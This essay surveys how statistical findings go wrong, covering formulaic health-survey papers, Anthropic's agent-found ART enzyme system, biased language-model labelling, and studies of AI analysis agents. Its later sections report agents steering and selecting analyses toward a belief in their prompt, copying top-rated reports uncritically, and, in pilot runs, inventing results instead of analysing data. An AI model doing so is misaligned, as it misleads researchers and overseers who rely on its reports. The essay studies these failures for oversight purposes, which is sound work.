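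In a commentary published alongside the study, *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) noted reports that similar manuscripts were overwhelming some journals, and suggested ways for editors, reviewers and readers to recognise them. Suchak and colleagues proposed that editors use a standard letter to reject formulaic papers before review. They also proposed that journals appoint statistical reviewers and require authors to explain any selection of data. They wanted data providers to issue application numbers, as the British health database UK Biobank does, so that others can trace who used the data and for what.

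The *Journal of Global Health* responded in July 2025 with reporting rules for studies of open databases. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* also describes concern about a wave of low-quality genetic studies based on UK Biobank, which already requires researchers to apply for access. Requiring an application therefore does not seem to be enough. An application can help by recording what a researcher planned to study, but it does not record the thousands of tests the researcher might run on a downloaded copy.

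None of these measures shows whether a published association is real. Data from a new NHANES cycle can test the association, but each cycle takes two years. A randomised trial could establish whether more vitamin C prevents depression, but it would be very expensive, and a trial that exposed people to cadmium would be unethical.

Because each survey cycle recruits new people, the researchers could have held out some cycles to test their findings. Those who left out years without explanation could have used those years this way, but did not. Other researchers have now published so many results from the old cycles that only future cycles are truly unseen.

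### Repeats beside an enzyme

CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as unusual repeats in the DNA of certain bacteria. Biologists later learned that these repeats belonged to an immune system. They form an array that holds RNA guides, which direct enzymes to matching genetic material. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had found another enzyme system with an array of repeats.

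The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search for such systems with programs that collect relatives of known components and sort them by features chosen in advance. In Anthropic's technical paper on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that these programs miss anything odd outside those features. Human experts can notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences, so the team wanted to know whether language models could notice them at that scale.

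Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside these enzymes, and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

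The system that Anthropic announced came from a detour in which one agent read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. It has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

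This resembles Rabbi Weissmandel's discovery of TORH at the start of Genesis, since nobody had specified the pattern or the place beforehand. Correcting for 3,564 tests would not cover it either, because the agent could have noticed any kind of pattern. But coincidence is a much weaker explanation here. If the four letters of DNA were independent and equally common, two given stretches of only 20 letters would match about once in a trillion comparisons. It is harder to tell whether the repeats do anything, because DNA often gets duplicated by accident and many repeats in genomes have no known function.

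Scientists can investigate that question with evidence from outside the sequence. The three parts of ART occur together across a family of enzymes, which would be surprising if the repeats were irrelevant. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also checked published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Constantin reports that up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array 15 minutes into an infection. The agent had noticed the pattern in DNA, so the RNA measurements were a fresh test, which useless repeats could have failed by producing no RNA.

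These results make it likely that the array is a working part of the phage, but the central claim about a system is incomplete because the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs, and does not know what ART does for the phage. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The article called the agents' work useful "grunt work" and accepted that reducing 200,000 candidates to a few was legitimate science.

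Establishing the function may take far longer than the 21.5-hour search, so a laboratory check is quick only compared with a health trial. But each step can give a clear negative result. If the purified enzyme does nothing to the RNAs under a range of conditions, the proposed mechanism becomes doubtful. By contrast, an author whose correlation disappears in one set of survey years can often find another.

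The two cases also differ in who has to check a false lead. Anthropic's scientists had to spend their own laboratory time on whichever reports they pursued, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. A researcher who publishes a false NHANES paper gains a publication and leaves the checking to reviewers and later researchers. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to announce ART before knowing its function, since the company sells the model that found it.

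### Who found it

Within days of the announcement, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already discovered the pattern. The team had not published the work but had discussed it with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

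Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he stopped using Claude.

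If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's statement makes the pattern more credible, for the same reason that the Friedmans wanted two codebreakers to reach the same solution. It also means Claude was not the first to find the pattern. If information about the Copenhagen work had somehow reached Claude, the agreement would be much weaker confirmation, though the laboratory results would still be valid. Evidence that ART is real therefore does not settle who deserves credit for finding it.

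How much humans guided the search depends partly on what counts as guidance. Anthropic says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but such direction can still involve a good deal of influence. The scientists chose the enzyme family, which alone narrowed 1.9 billion protein clusters to about 200,000, or one in 9,500. They also decided which of the 19 reports to take further. The enzyme in ART was already known, and Anthropic presented only the pattern around it as new.

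Yoon and colleagues support their account with transcripts of the agents' sessions and an analysis that traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fairly strong evidence that the agent reacted to the sequence it was examining. It does not show why the scientists chose reverse transcriptases, or whether something the model learned earlier made it more likely to stop at that enzyme.

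Anthropic had taken a precaution against that last possibility in a different project, which tested whether Claude could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the test included two targets from very recent competitions, so that the model could not rely on successful designs in its training data or online. Experimenters can take such a precaution when they set the problem, but in an open search for unknown systems they cannot tell beforehand whose unpublished work the result will resemble.

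## Language models that label a corpus or propose patterns in it

A collection of letters or speeches has no ready-made variables, unlike the American health survey, which recorded participants' blood pressure before anyone searched for correlations. To test whether one party's speeches are angrier than another's, someone has to read each speech and label it angry or not. Researchers used to hire students or online workers for this. Many now send each text to a language model with a short instruction, called a prompt, and enter the model's labels into an ordinary statistical test.

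The researcher has to choose a model, word the prompt, define the categories, and pick settings such as the "temperature", which controls how much randomness there is in the model's answers. These choices come before the test, so two people can start with the same texts, run the same test, and still be analysing different data.

### Two prompts with opposite findings

Suppose a historian has 2,000 letters to a newspaper about a new railway, half from the town and half from the villages, and wants to know which group was more hostile to the railway. The letters are of three kinds.

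| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Against the railway | 200 | 250 |
| Not against it, but complains about fares or noise | 150 | 40 |
| No criticism | 650 | 710 |

When the prompt is "Is the writer against the railway?", the model answers yes for 20% of the town's letters and 25% of the villages', so by this measure the villagers were more hostile (p = 0.007). When the prompt is "Is this letter negative about the railway?", it answers yes for 35% of the town's letters and 29% of the villages', so by this measure the townspeople were more hostile (p = 0.004). Both prompts are reasonable ways to measure hostility, and the model made no mistakes with either.

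Labelling errors can also create a false finding. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 letters from each group are hostile, but the model tends to miss sarcasm, which is more common in the town. It misses 60 hostile letters from the town and 10 from the villages. The model has labelled 96.5% of the letters correctly, yet its labels put hostility at 24% in the town and 29% in the villages, with p = 0.01. With ten times as many letters and the same error rates, p would fall below one in a trillion, because more data reduces chance variation but does not reduce the model's bias.

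In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records, where the true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. A labeller that made random mistakes in 15% of the records gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were almost 94% accurate, but their mistakes depended on which drug the patient had taken. They gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

Yang and Wang then had eight language models relabel the texts from two published studies. In the first, a trial of a reading programme, the effect on pupils' essays was 0.44 when human graders scored them and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. The model that agreed best with the graders did not produce the effect closest to theirs. The other study had found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more than it blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed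 this finding. The reversal doesn't prove that those two models were wrong, because the original labels came from online workers. Deciding whether a news item attributes something to officials takes judgement, as does deciding whether a complaint about fares is hostile.

Changing only the prompt can also have a large effect on the results. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that one model, Mistral, put the share of texts opposing abortion at 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and at 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share was 67.5% in the human labels.

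### How often the conclusions are wrong

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these problems. It defines "LLM hacking" as any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher set up the model, whether or not the researcher intended it. Eighteen models labelled texts for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The tasks covered subjects such as the politics of British party manifestos, hate speech and humour.

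They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half the groupings came from information in the original data, like an author's sex, and the rest from keywords, text length or random splits. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, then compared the conclusions. The table gives error rates for some of the models, with random labels for comparison.

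| Labeller | Finds an effect where human labels show none | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

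The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses with an effect and one for those without. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, it misestimated the size by 40.5% on average. Random labels rarely produce false findings because they are unrelated to the groups. The models produced false findings about five times as often as the 5% a researcher would expect, which suggests that many of their mistakes depended on the group, like the missed sarcasm in the railway letters.

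Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, so if those gave p = 0.06 and the model's gave p = 0.04, they counted a false finding even though the two barely disagree. The human and model estimates differed significantly in only 58–66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable. Larger models did better in this study, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' risk by almost 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by another 5 points.

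A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among about 90 combinations of 18 models and at least five prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect. For 98.1% of the hypotheses with a true effect, at least one combination hid it, and for 68.3%, at least one gave a significant effect in the opposite direction. Using only the seven best models still allowed a false effect in 69.7% of cases and a hidden one in 68.1%. A reader who saw only the chosen combination would see a good model and a sensible prompt, with no sign that others had been tried.

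High accuracy offered limited protection. On one task, some combinations scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Picking tasks on which human labellers agreed didn't help either. The prompt's level of detail and use of examples explained less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could account for. A single change of wording can reverse a finding, as with the railway letters, but no general style of prompt reliably prevents such reversals. The most useful warning sign was a p-value close to 0.05, where error rates approached 70%.

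### What human labels can fix

The obvious remedy is to have people label some of the texts. Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of doing this. Mixing human labels with the model's uncorrected ones left the rate of false findings at 30–38%. Discarding the model's labels and analysing only 100 human ones lowered it to about 10%. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

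This comparison favours people, because the human samples came from the same labels that served as the truth. In a real project, the labellers would make mistakes, and researchers could also choose what instructions to give them. The study is therefore better evidence of the models' bias than of people's reliability.

Some statistical methods also use human labels to correct the model's. In the sarcasm example, the historian could read a random sample of letters from each group and estimate that the model misses hostility in 6% of the town's letters and 1% of the villages'. Adding these to the model's figures of 24% and 29% gives 30% for both groups, which removes the false finding. But a small sample gives only rough estimates of the missed letters, so the corrected result has a wider margin of error. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. With as few as 100 human labels, a method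 called Confidence-Driven Inference held false findings to about 5%, but corrections of this kind missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than uncorrected mixing did.

A correction also doesn't stop a researcher from trying several models and prompts and reporting only the combination that gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the combinations in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

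### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because a researcher can run the whole analysis in private, find a prompt that works, and preregister it afterwards. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that the researcher develop the analysis on current models, then deposit the prompts, settings and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released after that date counts. The researcher cannot tune the prompts to that model because they are deposited before its release.

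The proposal works only if a prompt that produces a false result on one model tends not to produce it on the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. They asked models which of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They also showed models 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, but a dishonest researcher selling a diet would want that share to be higher. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day for at least 53% of the pairs.

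They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of the false results, 17 of 23 on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%) did not recur on the next model released. They also followed their own advice and preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not reproduce it on Grok 4.20.

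The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a threshold of 53 in 100 is easy to reach by luck. Tossing a coin for each pair would reach it 31% of the time. In the published table, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) reached the threshold, and combinations that reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time. Searching for a good combination on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Most of these "false results" may have been small fluctuations, which would probably vanish on a new model anyway.

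A prompt that exploits a weakness shared by many models is more dangerous. The reviews provide some evidence of shared weaknesses. Only 12% of review results were false, but a combination that produced a false result on one model did so again on the next 26% of the time. For example, sending ten reviews at once produced false results on three models released in a row, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

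Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who strategically preregisters either the combination with the strongest false result on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these attempts failed. When they looked at each company's models separately, at least half failed, though some of these samples were very small. The protocol did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. The median wait for the next release was about ten days.

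Someone could still preregister many combinations privately and publish only the one that succeeded. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not help, since four of the six models released after the preregistration gave a false result with at least one combination.

A more basic limit is that the new model labels the same texts. If the villagers' letters that survive happen to be more hostile than those that were lost, every future model will find the extra hostility. It will also find any chance pattern in the letters that prompted the historian's question.

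### When the system proposes the pattern

In the work described so far, the researcher supplied the hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a corpus for hypotheses automatically. It takes texts paired with an outcome, such as headlines and their click counts, and returns plain-language descriptions that predict the outcome.

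The method first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each embedding from about a thousand features, but it may use only a few of them for each text. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable idea, such as surprise. This stage does not use the clicks.

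A regression then picks out the features that best predict clicks. It penalises large coefficients, which forces most of them to zero, and the program adjusts the penalty until 20 features remain. To describe a feature, a language model compares ten texts in which the feature is strong with ten in which it is weak, and states the difference. The program collects three descriptions of each feature and has a second model apply each one to 200 other texts. It then keeps the description that best separates the texts in which the feature is strong from those in which it is weak.

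A description can be wrong about its feature, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much predictive power this could cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. They proved that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − d, where d = (1 − m)/q.

Here m is the share of texts with the feature that fit the description or the share of texts fitting the description that have the feature, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the share of all texts that lack the feature or the share that do not fit the description, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature raises the chance of winning a click test by 0.20, m is 0.9 and q is 0.95. Then d is about 0.105, and the description must predict a difference of at least 0.095. If m drops to 0.8, d exceeds 0.20, and the guarantee no longer rules out a difference of zero.

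The final test uses held-out texts. A language model labels each text according to the 20 descriptions, and a regression tests all 20 together. With a Bonferroni correction, each description must reach p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The correction doesn't have to include the thousand or so features the method started with, because the held-out texts weren't used to choose among them.

Movva and colleagues tried this on headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 passed, compared with at most 24 for each of three competing methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock won their click tests 16 percentage points more often than others, and those with a question for the reader won 12 points less often. These effects are modest, and the 20 headline descriptions together ranked a winning headline above a losing one 69% of the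 time, where guessing would give 50%. In a longer run on the speeches, 33 of 100 descriptions passed, and 28 of those still predicted a speaker's party after controlling for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study.

The standard run on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so a researcher could easily use up the holdout by running the method again with a different number of features.

A description may also pass because of some other factor. For example, speeches about a particular bill might come mostly from one party because of who was in power. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that a researcher can account for such known factors before choosing features.

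The held-out test also depends on a language model's labels, so it has the problems described above. The clicks are recorded data, but the labels for which headlines mention surprise come from the model. If the model tends to apply that label to any lively headline, and lively headlines get more clicks, the description will pass the test even if surprise itself has no effect. Holding out more headlines would not reveal this error, because the same model would label them too. A person could detect it by labelling a random sample of the headlines.

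## Agents that reach opposite conclusions from the same data

Even with a perfectly labelled corpus, researchers can reach opposite conclusions because they still have to choose the statistical analysis. In a 2022 study, Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams of human researchers the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. George Borjas and Breznau later found that teams with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, while teams with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite.

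Such studies take months or years to organise, and they record what each team reported but rarely what it tried and dropped. With AI agents, researchers can repeat the exercise with little effort, log every model the agents fit, and rerun them with only one part of the prompt changed.

### A belief added to the prompt

Miao and colleagues gave agents the same immigration survey but one of two political beliefs. The agents ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One prompt described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermined support for welfare. The other described a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought that immigration might even increase that support. Both prompts called for a rigorous analysis of the data and specified no particular result.

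In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results and used them to decide what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. Twenty agents worked from each belief. Miao and colleagues did the same for three other questions (whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index), which brought the total to 160 reports across the four questions.

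On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams that had stated a view. Each estimate is the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of support. The agents' averages differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap. That percentage partly reflects how strongly they worded the beliefs, so it doesn't mean that agents are 72% as biased as people.

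The agents disagreed far more than people did about statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. The z-statistics differed by 0.6 between the two groups of human teams and by 5.7 between the two groups of agents.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with attitudes to welfare was due to chance. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing effects, with a gap of 0.008 that can only have come from their choices of analysis. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, presumably because real data contain more correlations in both directions for an agent to choose from.

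A separate agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judged whether each reported analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. The gaps on the real data come only from reports that passed. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

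These pass rates show that opposite conclusions can both look sound to a reviewer, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI's verdict matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). An AI that passed 86% of the sample at random would have matched the human majority, which passed 78%, about as often (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70). All the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, much like the description in a published paper, but none of them saw the other 99 models.

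### Exploring and selecting

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as the agents moved towards different kinds of model, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. The gap widened again when each agent selected its main finding, because the chosen model fitted the agent's belief better than the average model from its tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

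The agents' notes show how exploration can go wrong even when each step is reasonable. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got similar, mostly negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration prompt wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the result, and decided to control for country and survey year. Many economists would share that concern, but it applied equally to the first agent's regression. In Gelman and Loken's notation, both agents were following φ(y), and the belief in each agent's prompt influenced which results it re-examined.

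Across all the agents' models, controlling for country made positive estimates somewhat less likely, so it did not favour the pro-immigration side. The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Models that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) usually gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals were much more likely to give positive ones. A pro-immigration agent's odds of using flows were about twice an anti-immigration agent's.

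An overseer needs different remedies for biased selection and biased exploration. Making an agent report the average of its 100 models would remove selection, but the average would still lean towards the kinds of model the agent had explored. Fixing choices in advance limits exploration only for those choices. When Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on one combined welfare score, opposing beliefs still produced a gap between the agents' estimates. The agents could still choose the countries, years, controls and type of model.

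A run of 100 models costs $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes. Someone who wants a particular answer could do one run with each of the two beliefs for $3.36 and publish the result they prefer.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, a counterpart to the p-value that measures how unusual a result is when the data stay the same and the analysis varies. Unlike the study of variations on the Genesis codes, the m-value covers the whole search space.

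Let t₀ be the reported result, such as a z-statistic. Let Π be a probability distribution over the defensible analysis paths, which gives the chance that an analyst would take each one. If T is the result of a path drawn from Π, then

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of paths with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high. This doubling works as it does in a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and a result at either edge has one near 0.

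The historian of comets and wars had 18 possible analysis paths and reported p = 0.03, which corresponds to a z-statistic of about 2.17. Suppose someone runs all 18 and only the historian's path gives a value that high. If an analyst is equally likely to take any path, Pr(T ≥ 2.17) is 1/18 and the m-value is 2/18, or 0.11. If six paths had reached 2.17, the m-value would be 0.67, and the finding would depend much less on the historian's choices. Now suppose again that only the historian's path reaches 2.17, but that only one analyst in 100 would take it because few would think of searching for "blazing star". The m-value falls from 0.11 to 0.02, even though the pamphlets and the 18 results are the same.

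Nobody knows the true Π, because people rarely record the analyses they considered and dropped. Miao and colleagues estimate it with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new analyses instead of resampling the data as an ordinary bootstrap does. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of a neutral one. Twenty agents work from each description and log all their statistical models. A reviewing agent removes models with serious errors, and the rest serve as the estimate of Π. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 remained after review, at a cost of about $100. The biased agents are useful because they try analyses that a neutral agent might never try.

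Estimates from the remaining models varied widely. About 71% were negative, and the middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single model. For this question, the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that the 42 human teams had reported. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, about 45 (5%) would have had an m-value below 0.05. About 121 (13.5%) did, and 1.8% were below 0.01. One anti-immigration team had reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which looks like overwhelming evidence. Its m-value was 0.03, because about 1.5% of the agents' models gave a z-statistic that low.

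Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it may also come from faulty standard errors in the human analyses. An AI reviewer had corrected such errors in the agents' models, whereas the human analyses were compared as the teams reported them. The survey has about 152,000 respondents, but the immigration figures vary only across about 107 combinations of country and year. A team that treated all its respondents as independent evidence could therefore get an extreme z-statistic without selective reporting.

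They also report that 40% of the statistically significant human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant models. The 40% figure is higher than the share among all human analyses, but it adds little because it counts the same 121 or so analyses against a smaller total. Those analyses are all significant because their z-statistics fall outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9.

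An m-value doesn't establish whether a result is right. An analyst who includes an important control that most others overlook may get a correct answer with a low m-value. A chance pattern in the surviving pamphlets could appear in all 18 of the historian's analyses and so have a high one. Running many defensible analyses side by side is usually called *multiverse analysis*, and *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises the same difficulty about it: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" The safest conclusion to draw from an m-value is about the report rather than the truth of its result, so a low value is a reason for an overseer to ask why the analyst took that path.

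### Which paths the agents take

The "blazing star" example shows how much an m-value can depend on Π, so it matters whether agents take the same paths as people. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their distribution with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The m-values from the two distributions had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both ranked the human analyses identically. They also agreed for 93% of the analyses on whether the m-value was below 0.05.

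Both figures are less reassuring than they look. Among results above the median of Π, a higher z-statistic always means a lower or equal m-value, whatever the shape of the distribution. Below the median, it means a higher or equal one. Two agent systems with similar medians will therefore rank the reports in nearly the same order, even if one explores much more widely than the other. A system that never gave an m-value below 0.05 would have agreed with Claude Code 86.5% of the time, compared with the 93% reported.

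Two systems can also agree because both miss the same paths. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 repeat a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. One hypothesis concerned the yearly change in clients' share of trading volume. At least 80% of the 158 AI runs produced an estimate of −3.7%, while the middle 80% of human estimates ranged from −3.8% to −0.1%. If these runs were used as Π, at least half the human teams would have an m-value of 0.2 or less, when only a fifth should.

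The harder hypotheses gave agents more choices about how to run the analysis. To test whether the market had become more efficient, common choices alone combine into 1,440 possible analyses. Agents usually fitted a straight-line trend, almost never used daily data, and rarely removed outliers or the start and end of the trading day. Their estimates were again less spread out than the human ones and centred on a different value, although on one of the simpler hypotheses, about clients' use of market orders, the agents' estimates were more spread out. Huang and colleagues call such departures from human practice "AI errors", but they take no position on whether the agents or the humans were right.

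Part of the contrast with Miao and colleagues comes from the set-up. The finance data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from only a description of them, and every run had the same neutral instructions. Miao and colleagues' agents could examine the data, held different beliefs, and were told to vary seven kinds of choice. An overseer can widen Π by asking for more variety, but the m-value then partly measures how much they asked for.

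On the immigration data, Miao and colleagues found that 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had also used. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared models in finer detail, on 174 separate decisions. No agent model matched any of 342 human models on all 174. Codex's models resembled human models about as closely as human models resembled one another, but Claude Code's were less similar.

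Results can also depend on which language model runs the agent. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, while every agent running Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio, another standard measure. A distribution of results from Opus alone would therefore include none based on autocorrelation.

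Their question about whether daily trading volume had changed exposes another weakness of the m-value. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers were correct, because the price of a share had roughly doubled. If these 150 results were used as Π, a claim of no change would have 40% of results below it and an m-value of about 0.8, which would make it look entirely typical even though hardly any agent had found it.

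### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would bring the agents' results closer together. Two AI reviewers scored and commented on each report, and the agents then revised their work. In response, 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But agents moved away from the middle about as often as towards it, so the spread of results hardly changed.

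Each agent then read the five highest-scoring reports. One hypothesis concerned price impact, or how far trading moves prices. Before any feedback, 56% of the agents had measured it trade by trade, and after reading the top reports 99% did. The range covering the middle half of their estimates shrank by 80%.

The agents seem to have copied the top five reports without checking whether a change made sense. Those reports were divided on how to measure trading volume, and 91% of the agents switched to a different measure. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 changed to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares changed to dollars. The spread on market efficiency more than doubled because the top reports introduced a new choice that agents then made inconsistently.

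Agreement among agents that have read the same reports is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as is agreement among health papers that use the same survey participants. Agents may see each other's work even if nobody shows it to them. In a trial run without isolation, Gao and Xiao noticed that agents could look at one another's files.

### How much a belief does by itself

Two other experiments found that a stated belief had less effect than in Miao and colleagues' study. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses on three datasets with four language models. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They fixed the quantity to be estimated and used five kinds of prompt, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that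 openly encouraged the agent to search for supporting evidence.

The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most insistent prompts, depending on the dataset. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Pressure also led to worse work. An AI auditor rejected 21% of the runs with the most sceptical prompt and 57% of those with the most insistent one. Even among the runs that passed, the level of support still depended on the prompt. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

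Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues, but with newer models (Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex). The researchers told some agents that they themselves believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher laws. Stating this belief changed which methods the agents used, but the average standardised effect barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 in both systems. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex. These increases are small enough to be due to chance.

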